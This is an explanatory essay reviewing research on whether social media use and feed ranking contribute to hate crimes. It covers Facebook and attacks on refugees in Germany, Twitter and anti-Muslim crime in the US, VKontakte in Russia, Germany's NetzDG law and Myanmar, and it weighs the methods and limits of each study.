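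### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, studied the attacks that followed the arrival of more than a million refugees in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Their 2019 draft, which describes the method in detail, covers 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two-thirds of the incidents were damage to refugee homes, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

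Facebook did not publish usage figures for each town, so the researchers counted people who had interacted with the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) and whose profiles gave a home town. The average municipality had about three such people per 10,000 inhabitants. To measure hostility, the researchers counted how many posts on that page each week contained the German word for refugee.

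They then tested whether attacks rose more in towns with many AfD users when the number of posts rose. This comparison removes permanent differences between towns, such as an established neo-Nazi scene, and anything that raises attacks equally everywhere in the same week. The estimate was:

extra weekly attacks per 10,000 refugees = 0.0000369 × extra posts × extra AfD users per 10,000 people

A busy week had about 123 more such posts than a quiet one, and Bochum and Hannover differed by about 2.86 AfD users per 10,000 people. Together, these differences correspond to 0.013 extra attacks, or about 35% of the average weekly rate of 0.038. The published version instead reports a 10% higher chance of an attack in a given week for each standard deviation increase in AfD use, according to *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Mueller, 2022).

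The AfD's share of the vote did not explain the pattern. The page's posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was weaker in weeks when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship held Germans' attention.

### When Facebook and the internet went down

People in towns with many AfD users might simply react more strongly to the same television news. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when people lost access to Facebook, using 313 cases in which a town had a severe internet outage in a given week and eight major Facebook outages across the country.

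The rate of attacks was about 70% below average during the internet outages and 40% below in the weeks with Facebook outages. In both cases, attacks no longer rose more in towns with more AfD users when anti-refugee posts increased. People in towns with internet outages also posted less on the AfD page, so they had not all switched to their phones.

The internet result rests on very few attacks. An average town had about one attack every 149 weeks, so 313 town-weeks would normally have included only two. To check whether chance could explain the results, Müller and Schwarz assigned imaginary outages at random 500 times. The real internet outages produced a stronger result than 97% of the imaginary ones, and the real Facebook outages produced a stronger result than 95%. This is reasonable evidence, but there were only eight Facebook outages, and other events in those weeks could have affected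 the number of attacks.

An outage would still have cut people off from the AfD page, private messages, groups and event invitations even if Facebook had shown every post in chronological order.

The link between posts and attacks was also stronger in towns whose AfD users received more likes and comments. This result is a little more relevant to ranking, because an engagement-based ranker would probably have shown those users' posts to more people. But users who attract many likes may also be more committed activists, with more influence offline.

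### Objections to the German study

The first version, released in 2018, drew criticism for its second measure of Facebook use. Müller and Schwarz wanted a measure that did not simply identify far-right towns, so they counted people who had interacted with the Facebook page of Nutella, a chocolate spread. They found home towns for 21,915 of them, about five per municipality. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) doubted that so few people could show how much a town used Facebook.

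Schwarz replied that no perfect measure existed and that he would have used municipal data if there had been any (Tidey, 2018, *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany*). Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) noted that Facebook could have helped by providing such data. The 2019 draft reports similar results with the AfD and Nutella measures, so the finding doesn't depend on Nutella alone. But both measures cover only people who interacted with a public page and disclosed where they lived.

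The blog also quoted the analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that the outages were poor evidence for filter bubbles. If a feed gradually changes how people see refugees, a few days without it should not make them peaceful. A sudden drop in attacks would make more sense if people used Facebook to organise them, or if fresh posts prompted people who already hated refugees.

Müller and Schwarz estimated about as large an effect on incidents at demonstrations as on property damage, in proportion to how common each was. The estimate for demonstrations was less precise and not statistically significant, so its lack of significance is not good evidence against organising.

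The large percentages also describe differences between towns, not Facebook's share of all the violence. The researchers told *The New York Times* that the effect accounted for about a tenth of anti-refugee violence, a figure that, according to the blog, should have come first.

### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime

In the United States, anti-Muslim hate crimes doubled after the 2016 presidential primaries. Counties with many Twitter users saw larger increases, but those counties may also have had more Muslims or differed in other ways. Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, therefore looked for something that had raised the number of Twitter users in some counties but was unrelated to hostility to Muslims.

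A working paper, Müller and Schwarz (2022), tests whether Twitter use leads to hate crime by studying the effects of South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, where Twitter first became popular in March 2007. Festivalgoers kept using Twitter after they went home, and their counties still had more users years later. The paper compares counties where the festival's followers joined Twitter that month with counties where its followers had joined earlier. Economists call the March 2007 sign-ups an instrumental variable, because they should affect hate crime only by changing Twitter use.

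Counties where Twitter use was one standard deviation higher had a 32% larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes. A difference of one standard deviation is equivalent to nearly six times as many users in an otherwise similar county. Twitter use was associated with more of these crimes only in counties with at least one organised hate group. The instrument did not predict changes in property crimes such as car theft, and there was no similar pattern for followers of other festivals.

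In *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis and got the same 32%. The relationship was weaker when they gave more weight to counties with larger populations, and stronger in urban areas. Their work makes a calculation error unlikely, but it can't rule out a hidden difference between the festivalgoers' counties and the rest.

In 2015, after Trump launched his campaign, hate crimes started to rise faster in counties with many Twitter users than in others. Twitter didn't begin ranking its feed until February 2016, so ranking can't have started the increase, though it may have added to it later.

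### Trump's tweets on golf days

Müller and Schwarz also examined whether Trump's own tweets about Muslims led to hate crimes. Hate crimes rose in the days after such tweets, but the same news could have prompted both. They used his golf outings to separate the effect of the tweets from that of the news. On the roughly 92 days he played in 2017, he tweeted about as often as on other days, but roughly twice as often about Muslims. If his golfing has no other connection with anti-Muslim feeling, any extra hate crimes that follow it should be due to the tweets.

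By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in Trump's tweets about Muslims raised hate crimes two days later by about 50%. A simple comparison of days with more and fewer such tweets gives an increase of only about 2%. Müller and Schwarz suggest that Trump may have tweeted about Muslims when hostility towards them was low, which would hide much of the effect in a simple comparison. But the large gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution, and Müller and Schwarz call the golf analysis suggestive.

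Even if the estimate is right, it measures the influence of a president. Cable news channels, especially Fox News, also mentioned Muslims more after his tweets, so people could have heard his message without using Twitter.

### A social network that spread from one university

The Russian study covers a longer period. VKontakte (VK) is a Russian network similar to Facebook. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006 while studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. His fellow students then brought in friends and relatives at home, so VK became popular sooner in the cities they came from.

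In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019, revised 2024), Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues used those home cities as an instrument for VK use. They controlled for the number of students from each city in older and younger year groups, in case cities that sent many students to the university differed from others.

They measured hate crime from 2007 to 2015 and existing nationalism by the 2003 vote for Rodina, a xenophobic party.

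| Support for Rodina in 2003 | Effect of 10% more VK use on victims of hate crime |
|---|---|
| Highest | +21.7% |
| Lowest | Close to zero |

Estimates across all cities gave no consistent evidence of an average effect, but they were too imprecise to rule out a large one. VK use did not predict more hate crime in 2004–2006, before the network became widely used, though the records for those years are incomplete.

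The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 people in 2018, using a method that let participants hide which statements they agreed with. Some saw a list of harmless statements, and others saw the same list plus one about feeling "annoyance or dislike" towards some ethnic groups. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people must have agreed with the extra statement, but nobody could tell who had.

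A 10% increase in the use of VK, a Russian social network, raised the share of people who agreed with a prejudiced statement by 9.5% when they were asked indirectly. There was no significant increase when people were asked directly. People in cities with more VK use therefore seem to have become more prejudiced but also more reluctant to admit it. Experiments that ask people directly about minorities could miss such a change.

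Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the German study can't show a lasting change of this kind. Hostile posts might only shift attacks to weeks with more posts, without raising the yearly total. The Russian study largely avoids this problem by counting crimes over nine years. But it compares cities with more and less VK use, so it also leaves open whether posts, contacts or the order of the feed made the difference.

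### Germany's law on removing hate speech

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful content promptly. A later version of *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares attacks on refugees before and after the law in towns with more and fewer AfD followers on Facebook.

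After the law, attacks fell by 1% more in a town for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers. Before it, attacks had followed similar trends in towns with many and few followers. On Twitter, the posts about refugees that remained online became less toxic, by 19% among the users who had been most toxic before the law and by about 5% among AfD followers.

The 1% figure may understate the effect. The researchers put the number of attacks on a scale similar to a logarithm and read the change as a percentage, which can be misleading when most towns have no attacks in most quarters. The 2022 version gives a figure of 0.8%, but its estimate corresponds to roughly one fewer attack per quarter for every 100 towns, compared with an average of 14, so the fall could be 6% or more.

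The researchers also combined data from 21 other countries to build a comparison that matched Germany's record before the law. By this comparison, the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year, counting those against groups other than refugees.

This is the best evidence that a platform's rules can affect violence, but it concerns moderation, which removes posts from chronological and ranked feeds alike. In January 2018, the month the fines took effect, Facebook also changed its ranker to favour comments, so the later results may partly reflect that change. But the fall in attacks had begun in the previous quarter, when the law was already in force.

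### Changing minds or finding accomplices

Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that the law improved social media users' attitudes to refugees. It reduced attacks by several people twice as much as attacks by one person, and they conclude that it worked partly by making attacks harder to coordinate. In Russia, VK increased ethnic hate crimes by individuals, but it increased those by several people more.

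In the United States, by contrast, only crimes by single perpetrators increased with Twitter use, and Müller and Schwarz think coordination is an unlikely explanation there. People may find it easier to plan an attack in a Facebook or VK group than in public tweets.

If social media mainly helps attackers find one another, as closed chats did in the British riots of 2024, reordering posts may do little to stop them. But a recommender can still connect attackers by suggesting the group or account through which they first meet.

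### Myanmar

The violence against the Rohingya in 2017 was on a larger scale than the crimes in these studies. Amnesty International partly blamed Facebook's algorithms, while Meta admitted failures in its safeguards but not in its ranking algorithm. The UN's investigators wanted an independent study of Facebook's role.

Comparing areas with more and less social media use, as was done in Russia, would work badly in Myanmar. The army chose where to attack, so the violence need not have followed local Facebook use. Posts could also have had effects outside the attacked areas, for instance by making the majority more willing to accept the campaign, and a study of attacks by district would miss those effects.

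The evidence on ranking in particular is thin. Neither the leaked 2019 Facebook memo nor the activist's account of the "flower speech" stickers shows how many people saw anti-Rohingya posts because of the ranker, or what those people then did.

The case against Facebook's understaffed moderation is stronger, because the effects of the German law suggest that removing more hateful posts can prevent some attacks. But most of the German attacks only damaged property, and better moderation might not have prevented violence by an army.

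### Data that would isolate the ranker

A platform could test how its feed ranking affects violence by changing the ranking for whole towns. For example, it could rank hostile posts about minorities lower in a randomly chosen half of Germany's municipalities, keep its moderation rules unchanged, and compare police records between the two halves a year later. The Indian feed experiment included millions of users, but it changed individuals' feeds and measured what they viewed and shared, not crime.

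Even a national experiment could detect only a fairly large effect. At the rate of 2015 and 2016, Germany would have about 1,560 attacks on refugees a year, or 780 in each half of the experiment. If attacks were independent of each other, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 10% either way. Attacks come in waves, so the real margin would be wider. The experiment would also miss any effect of ranking on what politicians write.

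Companies could also release the dates and places of past ranking changes. A change that reached some regions months before others would be a natural experiment. Twitter's introduction of a ranked feed is less useful because it came during the 2016 primaries, when Trump's campaign was also drawing attention to Muslims.

For individual attacks, investigators could obtain records of what the attackers saw in the preceding weeks and how each post reached them. A post from an account they searched for is different evidence from one that the ranking algorithm chose. Investigators would also need the same records for similar users who attacked nobody, since thousands of peaceful people may have seen the same posts.
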